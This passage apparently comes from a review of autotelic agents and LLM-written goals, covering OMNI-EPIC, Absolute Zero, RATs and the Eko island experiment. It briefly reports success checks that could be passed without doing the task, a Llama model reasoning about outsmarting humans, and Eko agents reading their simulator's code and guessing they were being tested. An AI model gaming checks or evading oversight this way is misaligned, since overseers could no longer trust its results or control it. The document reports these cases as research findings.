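A program can also be used to infer a goal from behaviour. Davidson and colleagues tried this in a later study of a game modelled on *Angry Birds*. Of the 135 people they contacted, 107 submitted at least one goal, and the researchers excluded 20 who hadn't meaningfully tried to follow the instructions. Participants explored each layout for at least 30 seconds, invented a goal with a points system, and recorded at least six attempts at it. An LLM drafted programs from these goals, and the researchers checked and corrected the programs.

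Each attempt is a single launch, with 100 possible powers and 360 possible angles. A computer can therefore simulate all 36,000 shots and score every one, which would be hopeless in the bedroom, where a game may take hundreds of actions. To infer a player's goal from a list of candidates, the method works as follows:

1. Run each candidate program on every possible shot.
2. Smooth the scores over neighbouring shots, since a near miss is still evidence of what the player was aiming at.
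3. Convert the scores into probabilities, so that a player with that goal is more likely to take a high-scoring shot.
4. Multiply together the probabilities of the shots the player actually took, and choose the goal with the highest product.

Suppose a player takes three shots, and goals A and B are equally likely beforehand. If the first shot is twice as probable under A as under B, the second is equally probable under both, and the third is four times as probable under A, then A is now eight times as likely as B.

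The researchers tested the method on 354 goals, asking it to pick the right one from two to eight candidates for the same layout. It did better than chance for every number of candidates. With four candidates, it beat the 25% expected by chance in all ten versions of the layouts. The researchers describe it as far from perfect, and a single shot reveals little. For goals held out during tuning, the method typically gave a player's actual shot only about 2.4 times the probability that a uniform guess would. The task was also easier than the one people face when watching an unfamiliar game, because the right answer was always on the list.

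The same simulations can measure how sensitive a goal's score is to small errors. For each goal, the researchers calculated how far the score drops, on average, when the best shot is off by up to two degrees in angle and two percentage points in power. Players had lower average scores on goals with a larger drop (a correlation of −0.52). Their difficulty ratings correlated only weakly with the drop, and only after they had played. An agent with a fast simulator could use this calculation to choose goals of suitable difficulty before attempting them, whereas Goal GAN had to attempt goals to learn how difficult they were. But simulating 36,000 shots is itself a lot of practice, so the calculation would save effort only where simulating is much easier than acting.

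### Programs without an agent

Davidson and colleagues propose their programs as richer goals for autotelic agents, but they didn't train an agent to pursue any of them. The goals would be hard to learn. In the bin game, an agent acting at random would rarely earn a point, because it would have to pick up a ball and release it so that it settled in the bin.

Relabelling might help, because the interpreter can run any program on any recording. An agent could check a failed attempt against thousands of other programs and keep the ones the attempt satisfied. The researchers did something similar when they ran all 98 games on every participant's play. They haven't tested whether a policy could learn from such records and apply what it learned from one program to another.

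The generator also works for only one room. The researchers translated the games by hand, wrote the tests for conditions such as "in" and "broken", and kept adding features to catch the generator's mistakes. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this effort and suggest that LLMs could take over some of it. The generator can combine its conditions in ways that nobody tried, but like DECSTR and ATLAS, it can't add new ones.

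### The five test goals as programs

The language was designed around the three bedroom goals, and it can express all of them. The bin game needs the two preferences shown above. The throw from the rug needs one, with "the player is on the rug" and "nothing is broken" inside the "hold". The tower can score a point per level, with no upper limit. An operator that records a measurement when a condition becomes true could also preserve the height of a tower that later falls.

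Davidson and colleagues also use Gareth Wild's project as an example. A program can state his goal in one line, as "for every space, the car is parked there once." To score it, an interpreter would need a list of the 211 spaces and a single record covering six years of shopping trips, but the researchers' interpreter scores one recording at a time.

The goal of doing well in school remains the exception. Davidson and colleagues suggest using a probability distribution over many programs, which would let an agent allow for several interpretations of the goal, such as high grades, difficult courses and a good reference from a teacher. Somebody would still have to write those programs and decide how to weight them. The fitness function was trained on games with clear scores, so it couldn't help with that.

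## Goals as code written by language models: OMNI-EPIC and Absolute Zero

Davidson and colleagues designed their goal language by hand, but in several systems an LLM writes the whole goal-achievement function in an ordinary programming language, usually Python. A goal can be anything a programmer could write a test for. If no existing function tests whether a lamp is broken, the LLM can write one, which the Goal Program Generator can't do, as long as the simulator tracks the necessary facts.

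Running the code is also more predictable than asking an LLM to judge each attempt. But the code has to match the goal it came from, and the LLM has to choose which of endlessly many possible goals are worth coding.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

Selecting tasks by learning progress alone still leaves too many, since an agent could keep improving for years at kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different spots. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) proposed asking an LLM which tasks are interesting. They reasoned that people write a great deal about what interests and bores them, and that LLMs learn from that text.

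The OMNI paper tested the idea in Crafter with 15 tasks considered interesting, such as collecting wood. It added 90 boring variations, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 dummy tasks that the agent always failed. OMNI chooses tasks by learning progress but multiplies a task's weight by 0.001 if the LLM labels it boring, so the agent practises an interesting task 1,000 times as often as a boring one with equal learning progress.

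| How the agent chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned | All tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| Learning progress and the LLM's opinion | 14 | 82 |

The agent helped by the LLM even learned more of the boring tasks, probably because collecting one piece of wood is good practice for collecting seven. However, Zhang and colleagues had decided which tasks were boring. The experiment shows that an LLM can recognise a trivial variation, which is easier than predicting what people would find interesting.

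In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 also proposed the tasks and wrote code to check them. Each check was a list of states for the agent to reach in order. To pick up an apple and put it down, for example, the agent had to be holding the apple and then not holding it. For "slice the potato with the knife", the list required the potato to be in view, then the knife to be in view, and then the potato to be sliced, but it didn't require the agent to use the knife.

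### How OMNI-EPIC creates a task

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) goes further by having an LLM write the simulated world as well. The agent is a simulated R2D2 robot that can drive forwards or backwards, turn, jump or do nothing. The system keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with three descriptions, and adds to it as follows:

1. The system picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves similar ones, including tasks the robot failed. An LLM reads them and describes a new task in English.
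2. An LLM writes Python code for the world, the reward, the conditions that end an attempt, and the success check. If the code crashes, the LLM sees the error message and tries to fix it. After five failed repairs, the system drops the task.
3. Another LLM compares the task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interesting.
4. The robot trains for two million steps, starting from the policy for the most similar task it has solved.
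5. The success check decides whether the robot has learned the task. If it hasn't, the LLM can revise the code once for another attempt. The task then joins the archive as a success or a failure.

In one run, for example, the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The LLM then proposed a bridge with both, and the robot learned to cross that too. When the robot failed an obstacle course, the LLM proposed one with fewer obstacles.

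The reward and the success check are separate functions because they have different purposes. For "run forward", the reward might depend on the robot's speed, which gives the robot feedback at every step, while the check only tests whether it has passed a certain point. Faldor and colleagues also argue that the robot is less likely to exploit flaws in the check because it never trains on the check.

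The robot has a separate policy for each task and doesn't choose its next task. OMNI-EPIC is therefore autotelic only if the LLMs count as part of the agent, just as XLand is autotelic only if its training system does.

### What the robot learned

Faldor and colleagues first generated 200 tasks without training a robot, assuming that it would succeed at all of them. The tasks ranged from football to search and rescue, and many had moving platforms or buttons to press. None of the three starting tasks had moving objects, but the example code in the prompts included a boat that sets off when the robot presses a button.

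OMNI-EPIC then ran the full system five times. In the run it describes in most detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed to learn 6, and the filter rejected 1. Building on old policies clearly helped. Across five repetitions with 25 tasks, the robot typically learned 63% of tasks this way and 37% when it started each task from scratch.

The prompt's contents also mattered. The robot learned only seven tasks when the LLM didn't see the robot's failures, and five when the LLM saw random tasks instead of similar ones. It learned none when the prompt no longer asked for learnable tasks. That last result probably exaggerates the effect, because the altered prompt also asked for rich environments with many objects, which would make tasks harder. The researchers show only one run of each variation.

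Finally, 50 people watched videos of the robot and decided whether it had completed its task. They agreed with the success check 72.7% of the time. The study didn't test whether people found the tasks interesting.

### Code that checks the wrong thing

Some of the disagreement may come from the code, which Faldor and colleagues published. In one task, the robot has to push a cube into a target zone. The success check uses a variable named for the cube's distance to the zone, but the function that calculates it measures the *robot's* distance. The robot can therefore succeed by driving into the zone without the cube. The code for a similar task measures the right distance, so the LLM could write it correctly.

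In another task, the robot has to push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump onto the top of the wall. The check passes if the robot touches the wall anywhere, so it could drive around the box and bump into the side of the wall.

In a third task, the robot must pick up bricks, metal and wood on a building site and put each piece in the right bin. This robot can't pick anything up. The code counts a piece as picked up when the robot touches it, and as in the bin when it touches the bin. The bins are solid blocks, so nothing could go inside them. This task comes from the long run without training, in which nothing revealed the problem.

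These errors weaken the argument for a separate success check. In the cube task, the reward has the same flaw as the check, since the robot gets it for approaching the zone. The reward therefore trains the robot to do the wrong thing even if the robot never exploits the check. Davidson and colleagues could check their programs against recordings of people playing, but no such recordings exist for a newly generated task. A second LLM could instead look for ways to pass the check without doing the task.

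### One agent for many coded goals

Pourcel, Carta and colleagues (2024) came closer to a fully autotelic agent in *Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL*. An LLM writes goals as code for reward functions, guided by estimates of how difficult and learnable they are. The system then samples goals according to learning progress, and a single goal-conditioned agent practises them.

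In experiments they call preliminary, the researchers found that their system produced a higher proportion of learnable goals than a version of OMNI-EPIC adapted to train a single agent. This proportion is an incomplete measure, because a system could raise it by proposing only easy goals.

*CODE-SHARP* (2026) builds new goals from old ones. An LLM writes each skill as a Python program that rewards the agent for reaching some state, and the program can call programs for skills discovered earlier. Suppose the agent can already collect wood and place a table, and the new skill is making a pickaxe, which needs both. If the agent has no wood, the system directs it to collect some first. The agent then only has to learn the new step. The LLM also revises existing skills, which can improve them.

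An LLM can also change the environment while keeping the goals the same. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, also from 2026, has an LLM write variations of Craftax that prepare an agent for the full game. The agent's average score was 17% higher than with the strongest alternative, and it won some late-game fights in which earlier methods had no success.

### Absolute Zero: a model that sets its own problems

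Developers often train LLMs to reason by giving them maths and coding problems whose answers a program can check. People usually have to collect these problems, but in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single LLM both proposes and solves them.

Every problem is based on a program, an input, and the output that the program produces from that input. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 1, the input is 3 and the output is 7. The model hides one of the three and has to work it out:

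- *Deduction*: given the program and 3, predict 7.
- *Abduction*: given the program and 7, find an input that produces it.
- *Induction*: given a few pairs, such as 3 and 7 or 5 and 11, and a short description, write the program.

Python checks the answers. In abduction, any input that gives the right output counts, even if it differs from the proposer's. In induction, the solver's program also has to work on input-output pairs the solver wasn't given, so it can't just list the examples.

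Python also checks each proposal. The program has to run without errors, avoid certain packages that could harm the system, and give the same output when run twice, which excludes programs that depend on chance. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it.

### Paying the proposer

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

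r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

Suppose the solver attempts each problem eight times:

| Correct attempts | s | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues write that moderately difficult problems get the highest reward. The formula itself gives the most reward to the hardest problem that the solver gets right at least once, but very hard problems are risky to propose. If the solver has a 2% chance of success on each of eight attempts, it will usually fail them all, and the proposer's reward will average only about 0.13. With eight attempts, the average reward peaks at about 0.65, for problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. Goal GAN's rule of intermediate difficulty, by contrast, treats every goal within its bounds as equally good.

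The researchers call this a learnability reward, but it measures difficulty, so unlike a reward for learning progress, it would keep rewarding problems that the solver can only guess at.

### What self-set problems taught the model

The main test used two versions of Qwen2.5, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. The coding version's average score on coding and maths benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 problems collected by people, scored 48.6. Most surprisingly, the coding version's maths average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it practised only on code. Models that other researchers had trained on human-collected coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in maths.

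Larger models gained more. The coding versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points.

Learning to propose good problems contributed little to this improvement. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and used the proposer with just its prompt, the general version of the model scored 45.4 instead of 46.8. It had started at 39.8, so most of its gain didn't depend on rewarding the proposer. Showing the proposer its earlier problems, so that it would write different ones, added 3 points. The variety of the problems may therefore matter more than precisely adjusting their difficulty.

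A Llama model trained in the same way on self-set problems also produced some worrying reasoning. It once wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that such systems still need human oversight, even if people no longer supply the problems.

Absolute Zero fits the definition of an autotelic agent better than OMNI-EPIC does, since the same model sets goals, pursues them and learns from doing both. But its goals are much narrower than OMNI-EPIC's. A program can be about almost anything, but the model only tries to predict an output, find an input or write a program.

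### Evolving tasks and models together

In Absolute Zero, one model and its problems develop together. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a population of models. Its system, AC/DC, creates new models by blending the weights of existing ones and adding noise. A larger "scientist" LLM writes the tasks, each with a question, an answer and a scoring function in Python.

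The scientist starts from an existing task and makes it harder, easier or just different, depending on how many of the current models can solve it. A judge LLM compares the new task with the three most similar ones and rejects it if it isn't new enough. The scientist then attempts its own task, which helps expose errors in the scoring code. If none of the models can solve a task, the system goes back to the task it was based on.

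AC/DC keeps models that solve many tasks, as well as models that solve different tasks from one another. Dai and colleagues measure the result by *coverage*, the share of questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly. If one model gets only the first two of five questions right and another gets only the next two, each scores 40% but their coverage is 80%.

Across four families of models, groups of eight covered 10.2 percentage points more of the benchmark questions than a single much larger model, and 3.0 points more than GPT-4o. Because each group had eight chances and the single models had one, a fairer comparison is with one ordinary model answering eight times. The groups' average advantage over that model was 2.0 points. Coverage also assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. When the system had to choose one answer, the Qwen2 group went from 8.8 points ahead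 of the larger model to 2.2 points behind it.

### Whose idea of interesting?

OMNI-EPIC's filter accepts a task that meets any one of several criteria, such as being new, surprising, fun to watch, useful or not too easy. Almost any task could meet one of these, and in the main training run the filter rejected 1 of 23 tasks. The first prompt's request for interesting tasks may therefore matter more than the filter.

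Faldor and colleagues did test the two together. Without them, the system generated less varied tasks, measured by how widely their text and code spread across a grid. But this comparison used only three runs of each version. Even if all three runs of the full system scored higher than the other three, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. The full system also solved the most tasks that an LLM rated interesting. But an LLM had already filtered those tasks for interest, so its ratings aren't independent evidence.

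In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) compared LLMs' opinions with people's directly. They asked 63 people recruited online and 12 LLMs to rate how interesting and how difficult a set of competition maths problems and variations were. The models' average ratings of interest explained between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's averages. When the researchers split the people into two halves, one half's averages explained 72% of the variation in the other's. Some models therefore predicted people's average interest about as well as other people's ratings did.

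The models did worse at reproducing the range of human opinion. Only Mistral 7B, a small model, came close to the spread of ratings that people gave. Combining several models helped, but a system that relies on a single LLM will probably miss goals that appeal to only some people, which might well include Gareth Wild's car park project.

Reasoning models also seemed to rate interest and difficulty as nearly the same thing. Their ratings of the two shared at least 90% of their variation, compared with an average of 47% for people. If the same holds for other kinds of task, a filter based on such a model would mostly duplicate a difficulty rule and reject goals that are easy but delightful.

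### Goals that code can't check

A system that requires working code favours goals that are easy to code. OMNI-EPIC drops a task if the LLM can't get its code to run. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to write code that checks whether a robot has built a castle or arranged boxes to look like an elephant. They tried having a model judge images of the robot instead, but the models of the time weren't accurate enough. Newer models are better at this, though they still make mistakes.

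One compromise is to use code where possible and an LLM judge elsewhere. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) did this in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*. To explore what models can do, they had GPT-4o invent tasks for itself, including creative writing and legal interpretation. Of 5,000 proposals, 1,330 passed a filter for being "interestingly new", and people considered 92.2% of the tasks they reviewed clear and valid. The automated scores mostly matched people's judgements (F1 score of 0.86), but they were slightly too generous and less reliable on very difficult tasks.

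This keeps goals such as writing a good story in the goal space, but makes the reward less reliable. An agent that trained on both kinds of goal might still come to choose the ones with exact checks more often, because they would give it clearer feedback and so it would appear to make more progress on them.

### The five test goals as code

Python can express all the scoring that the three bedroom goals need, but an LLM has to write it correctly. For the bin game, the code can loop over every ball and keep a running score, but the LLM has to define what distinguishes a throw from a drop. For the tower, a reward function can return the height, and one OMNI-EPIC task already measures a tower's height, though the robot's goal there is to knock it down. But the archive records only success or failure, so the LLM would also have to set a height that counts as success. For the throw from the rug,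 code that runs at every step can record whether the player stepped off, but the LLM could easily leave out a condition, as it left out the cube. Code could keep a list of the spaces Gareth Wild still needs, as long as it doesn't clear the list at the start of each attempt. An LLM could write a scoring function for doing well in school, but the function would capture only one reading of the goal. Absolute Zero can't pursue any of the five goals, because it has no world to act in beyond its programs.

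## Agents that play before they are given a task: RATs and Eko

Absolute Zero trains the model that sets its goals, but two systems from 2026, RATs and Eko, leave the model unchanged. Each puts an existing LLM in control of a body, gives it no task, and lets it save what it learns in files. RATs saves programs for a robot arm, while Eko mostly saves written notes. Because everything the agent learns is in the files, researchers can measure how much play helped by giving the files to another agent or deleting parts of them.

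### How RATs plays

Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, introduced RATs, short for Robotics Agent Teams. It builds on a technique called Code-as-Policy, in which an LLM controls a robot by writing a short Python program. The program calls ready-made functions, such as one that finds an object in a camera image. Usually a person supplies the task, but during play RATs finds its own:

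1. An LLM receives a description of the scene, a list of the skills learned so far with their success rates, and the results of recent tasks. It proposes several new tasks in words, such as "I wonder if I can pull the walkie-talkie closer to me".
2. The system scores the proposals with a formula and picks the highest.
3. Other LLMs plan the task, write the program and check each step. If the robot fails, one of them diagnoses the problem and the robot tries again, up to a fixed number of times.
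4. After a success, the system extracts reusable functions from the program and adds them to a library. After a failure, it saves a short lesson, for example that the gripper closed too high above a thin toothpaste tube.

The library also tracks each function's success rate. Once a function has been used at least ten times, it is hidden from the planner if its success rate is 20% or lower. In one run of 50 rounds, the library grew to 27 functions. In round 25 the robot learned to slide a shoe towards itself, and five rounds later it used the same function to slide a Bluetooth speaker.

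### Scoring a task before trying it

The core of the formula is

score = N × 4r(1 − r)

N measures novelty. It is the average of 1/√(n + 1) over each pairing of an object with a skill that the task needs, where n is the number of earlier attempts at that pairing. A pairing the robot has never tried contributes 1, and one it has tried three times contributes 0.5. The other variable, r, is the average success rate of the skills needed. The second factor is 1 at r = 0.5 and 0.36 at r = 0.9, and it falls to 0 when the skills always fail or always succeed.

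The system doesn't use the raw success rate, because a skill might have worked once by luck. It uses the lower end of a confidence interval instead. In one round, the robot faced a cabinet with a partly open drawer, a cloth and a box of tissues. The LLM made five proposals, one of which the system ruled out because the simulator didn't support it. The other four were all new, so N was 1 for each:

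| Proposed task | r | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Close the drawer | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Pull the drawer further open | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Lift the tissue box | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Put the cloth in the drawer | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The robot's lifting function had worked 5 times out of 12 (42%), and the cautious estimate of its success rate was 19%. The robot tried to lift the box and failed four times. The system then drafted a new function for centring the gripper on an object.

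This caution makes the rule favour easier tasks than the formula appears to. A skill used 12 times needs nine or ten successes for its estimate to be close to 0.5, so skills that usually work score highest.

Unlike Goal GAN, RATs can estimate the difficulty of a goal it has never tried, as long as it has used the necessary skills before. But like the proposer's reward in Absolute Zero, the score doesn't account for learning progress. The novelty factor partly makes up for this by lowering the score each time the robot repeats a skill on the same object, but it doesn't help if the robot keeps finding new objects.

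The goals are also simpler than their wording suggests. Zhang and colleagues prompt the LLM to play a child of three or four and propose a simple, single-step task. In one of the two simulators, another LLM then translates the task into predicates, such as "the butter is on the plate". They forbid the predicate for stacking because the simulator doesn't support it. So although an LLM proposes these goals in English, they take the same form as DECSTR's goals, which could include stacks.

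### How much of the gain came from play

RATs played for 50 rounds in each of two simulators, LIBERO-PRO and MolmoSpaces. Zhang and colleagues then froze its library of learned skills and tested RATs on tasks from each simulator's benchmark. They compared it with CaP-Agent0, a simpler Code-as-Policy agent with no learned skills. On LIBERO-PRO, RATs succeeded in 43.8% of trials and CaP-Agent0 in 23.2%. On MolmoSpaces, the rates were 38.0% and 21.0%.

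Most of this improvement didn't come from play. RATs also plans, checks and retries more carefully than CaP-Agent0, and would do so even if it had never played. A further experiment on LIBERO-PRO separated the two effects:

| Source of learned skills | Used by CaP-Agent0 | Used by the full RATs system |
|---|---|---|
| No play | 23.2% | 36.3% |
| Play with random tasks | 24.7% | 38.3% |
| Play with tasks chosen by RATs | 32.3% | 44.3% |

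Better planning and checking added about 13 percentage points, and play added another 8. On MolmoSpaces, the corresponding figures were about 12 and 5.

The choice of tasks clearly mattered for CaP-Agent0, which gained 9 points from the skills RATs had chosen to practise and less than 2 from random play. With the full system, the difference was 6 points, which could be due to chance because each version had only 300 trials in that comparison. Random play also replaced the whole method of choosing tasks, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the formula from the benefit of having an LLM propose sensible tasks.

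With the learned skills, CaP-Agent0's success at closing things on MolmoSpaces rose from 36% to 62%, but its success at picking things up fell from 23% to 14%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a skill can hurt performance when it doesn't fit the task.

Play also uses many tokens (the units of text that an LLM processes), about 30 million for 50 rounds. For a fair comparison, the researchers let CaP-Agent0 use a similar number on extra attempts at the test tasks. Its success rate rose to only 26.0%, compared with 32.3% when it used the skills from play.

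The skills from LIBERO-PRO also raised CaP-Agent0's success rate in RoboSuite, a simulator where RATs had never played, from 40.3% to 49.1%. The largest gain was in lifting an object with two arms, from 10% to 34%, even though the robot had practised with only one. In the paper's example, the LLM wrote new code that followed the same steps as the stored functions instead of calling them, so the library served partly as a set of worked examples.

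With the same skills, a physical robot succeeded in 38.8% of trials on two cube tasks, compared with 30.0% without them. With 80 trials for each version, that difference could easily be chance. The difference was clearer with skills from MolmoSpaces. The robot swapped two cubes or closed a drawer in 15 of 60 trials with those skills and 2 of 60 without them.

### Thirty hours on an island

RATs plays to become more useful, and its prompts tell it what kind of task to invent. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) asked what a capable agent does with much less direction. Their agent, Eko, is an ordinary coding assistant connected to a body on a simulated island. The island has platforms of various heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko reads the position of every object as text and can move, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things. Nobody tells it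 that new cubes appear if it throws the rock hard enough.

In the main experiment, thirteen agents using Claude Opus 4.7 each spent thirty hours alone on their own copy of the same island. Each session started with the word "Begin". Whenever an agent stopped, it received an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour, the system put the objects back in their original places and cleared the agent's conversation. Only the agent's files survived, including a log of what had happened, a file of knowledge and techniques, and any programs it had written. An agent could therefore pursue a goal for more than an hour only if its files led it back to that goal.

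Cloos and colleagues isolated the agents from the internet, the simulator's code and one another. In early runs without this isolation, some agents read the code that defined their world, and some worked out that they were in an experiment. The researchers caution that self-directed play can conflict with following instructions and could weaken oversight, so such play needs safe settings and extra monitoring.

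The agents set themselves a wide range of goals:

- Agent 9 spelled "EKO" with 31 cubes. It later arranged ten cubes like bowling pins and aimed the rock at them. After accidentally throwing the ring into the sea, it built a heart in the ring's memory.
- Agent 1 built a monument surrounded by eight cubes, then set out to jump from cube to cube around the whole circle without touching the ground.
- Agent 13 set itself the challenge of putting a cube on all eleven platforms in one session.
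- Agent 12 drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. It checked its notes for what it had already made and chose something new, such as a sailboat to accompany an anchor.

After each reset, Agent 12's earlier drawings were gone and it had no memory of them. It could continue the series without repeating itself because its notes listed the figures it had finished.

### Four signs of play

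Cloos and colleagues identify four signs of play, which they connect to classic writing on the subject. First, the agents made up unnecessary rules, as in the circuit without touching the ground. They returned to old activities in new forms, as with Agent 12's drawings. They used make-believe, as when Agent 10 laid out a clock face and, at 16:00 in the real world, stood at four o'clock as the hour hand. Finally, they pursued goals for their own sake, without becoming strongly attached to them.

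Agent 10's attempt to juggle is an example of a goal pursued for its own sake. Its notes from earlier sessions listed juggling two cubes as an unsolved challenge. The agent wrote a program to throw and catch them, and when the program reported ten perfect rounds, it recorded the achievement and built a monument to it. It then tried fifty rounds, which took 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come back down. The agent realized that its program had been grabbing most of the cubes again just after releasing them. It made the program wait, completed ten real rounds in 30.7 seconds, and corrected its notes.

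Nobody would have penalized the agent for keeping the false record, so this is good evidence that it applied a standard it had set itself. It is weaker evidence that the agent was only loosely committed to its goal, since it made some effort to achieve it properly. The episode also shows how a faulty check can mislead an agent, because the false result stayed in its notes until a longer test produced an impossible number.

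### What the notes were worth

The researchers tested whether the agents had learned anything by giving them four tasks in a fresh copy of the island, with an hour for each. They compared the thirteen experienced agents with thirteen new ones that had the same model and instructions but blank notes.

| Task | Agents with thirty hours' experience | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
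| Put objects on the Spire, the tallest platform | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing any platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

The island starts with only enough cubes for two towers of five, so an agent needs the trick with the rock to build more. Cloos and colleagues removed every mention of that trick from Agent 2's files and tested the edited agent five times on each task. Its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other three tasks didn't change. This is strong evidence that Agent 2's advantage at building towers came from knowing the trick.

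Some notes made the agents perform worse. Agent 7 had recorded that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. After the researchers deleted this false note, the agent built taller towers. Agent 12 had noted that jumping was useless for climbing and that it shouldn't waste time trying. It never got onto a platform in thirty hours, although the other agents did so by jumping. Once an agent has written down that something is impossible, it may never try again and so never discover its mistake.

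In a third case, the researchers deleted Agent 1's notes on a technique that they hadn't known their island allowed. A cube thrown in the middle of a jump goes much higher, because it keeps some of the agent's upward speed. An AI coding model had added this rule when it wrote the island's code, and six of the thirteen agents discovered it. Without the notes, Agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a cube on the Spire. But it got more objects onto the Spire in the other task, probably because it went back to placing them, which was slower but more reliable.

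The researchers tested the deletions on only three agents, which they had selected, and compared play only with no experience at all. The results show that thirty hours on the island taught the agents useful things, but thirty hours of assigned exercises might have taught them more. RATs' comparison with random tasks is better evidence that the choice of activity matters.

### Did the instructions make the agents play?

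One of the agents' starting files described each agent as a naturally curious character that got bored easily and loved exploring. That sounds like an instruction to play, so the researchers ran five more agents without this file and with a much shorter prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

This result is useful, but some of the encouragement remained. The agents still received an automatic message with a request not to stop and to do whatever they wanted, and their memory files still came with instructions to record events and techniques. The comparison also covered only the kinds of activity the agents took up, not how playful they were.

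Agents using other models also received the full description of a curious character but did much less with it. Only one of five agents using GPT-5.5 reported building a tower, and none of five using Kimi K2.6 reported making a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or working on their files. Each model ran in its own coding software, which may explain part of the difference. The description seems to have been neither necessary nor sufficient for varied play, and the choice of model and software seems to have mattered more.

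### An LLM as the judge of playfulness

Cloos and colleagues also used LLMs to judge how much the agents played. In one analysis, an LLM read the records of 23 runs and found 682 episodes of play, an average of 38 per run with Claude, 22 with Kimi and 15 with GPT-5.5. An episode had to involve actions in the world, not just talk, and the LLM's instructions allowed it to report no play.

Even so, the criteria were generous. A new goal the agent set itself counted as a sign of play, but an agent with no assigned task has no other kind of goal. Changing or abandoning a goal also counted. Agent 1, for example, wanted to put the ring on top of the Spire. The ring didn't fit there or on the next platform, so the agent settled for a third. The judge counted this as a goal held lightly, but an agent following orders might have made the same change.

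A second analysis used stricter criteria with examples of human play. Just moving a ball towards a target no longer counted as making up rules. The judge, Claude Opus 5, compared three Claude models without being told which was which. The largest, Opus 4.7, scored about five times as high as the smallest, Haiku 4.5, on each of the four signs. These scores were totals across all of an agent's episodes, so they partly measured how much the agent did. The judge was also from the same model family as the agents it scored, and LLM judges make mistakes even on simpler questions.

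### Where the goals come from

Bowling, basketball and drawing constellations are human activities that appear in the training data of the agents' models, so the agents may have taken these goals from memorized examples. Cloos and colleagues reply that memorization can't be the whole explanation, because the agents acted in a world they had never seen and learned things there that helped with later tasks.

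This reply is more convincing about the agents' skills than about their goals. An agent could not have learned from text how high a cube would fly on this particular island. But the idea of knocking down ten pins was already familiar, and the agent only had to find a way to do it with cubes and a rock. A borrowed idea can still be a goal, though. The people in Davidson and colleagues' bedroom study had also seen basketball before they threw balls into a bin.

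An earlier experiment produced much duller goals. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a folder of files and told it to propose its own tasks. It chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that checked for square numbers, all common exercises in the text such models learn from. It also repeated tasks when it had not recorded finishing them. Its tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to record each task, what it did and the result.

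Eko used a far stronger model and did not have to propose a task in a separate step. Its surroundings probably also mattered, since a folder of code suggests writing another program, while an island with cubes and a ring suggests building and throwing things. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these made Eko's goals more interesting, but in both, good notes helped an agent avoid repeating itself.

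### Can an agent play without being curious?

Calling Eko curious would be controversial. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current LLM agents explore only by chance. An LLM's weights stay fixed while it is in use. New observations change the text it responds to, but the function that turns text into a response stays the same. They would reserve the word "curious" for a system that does four things:

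1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. It improves those predictions using what it observes.
3. It chooses actions because it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. It keeps the improvements after the conversation has ended.

For open-ended curiosity, the system must also decide for itself what to investigate. Amayuelas and colleagues don't insist on changing the model's weights, since the predictions could be in a separate file of hypotheses. But they don't think saving skills or notes is enough, because curiosity should change what an agent tries to find out, and a saved skill only changes how it acts.

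One objection is that an LLM does learn within a conversation, because its predictions improve as it reads more observations. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this could meet the first two conditions, but reply that it doesn't make the agent choose actions based on what it would learn from them, and that the improvement is lost when the conversation ends.

By this standard, RATs does not meet the third condition. Its success rates are simple predictions, and these predictions improve with practice. But the score favours tasks that are new and moderately difficult rather than tasks that would make the predictions more accurate.

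In Eko, Agent 1 threw a cube in the middle of a jump and expected it to reach a height of about 26 units, but it reached 32. The agent guessed that the cube had kept some of its thrower's upward speed. If so, a throw made while falling should peak lower than one made from standing. The agent tried this, and the cube reached 16.3 instead of 19.6. The agent wrote the rule down and used it to plan a new experiment after the next reset.

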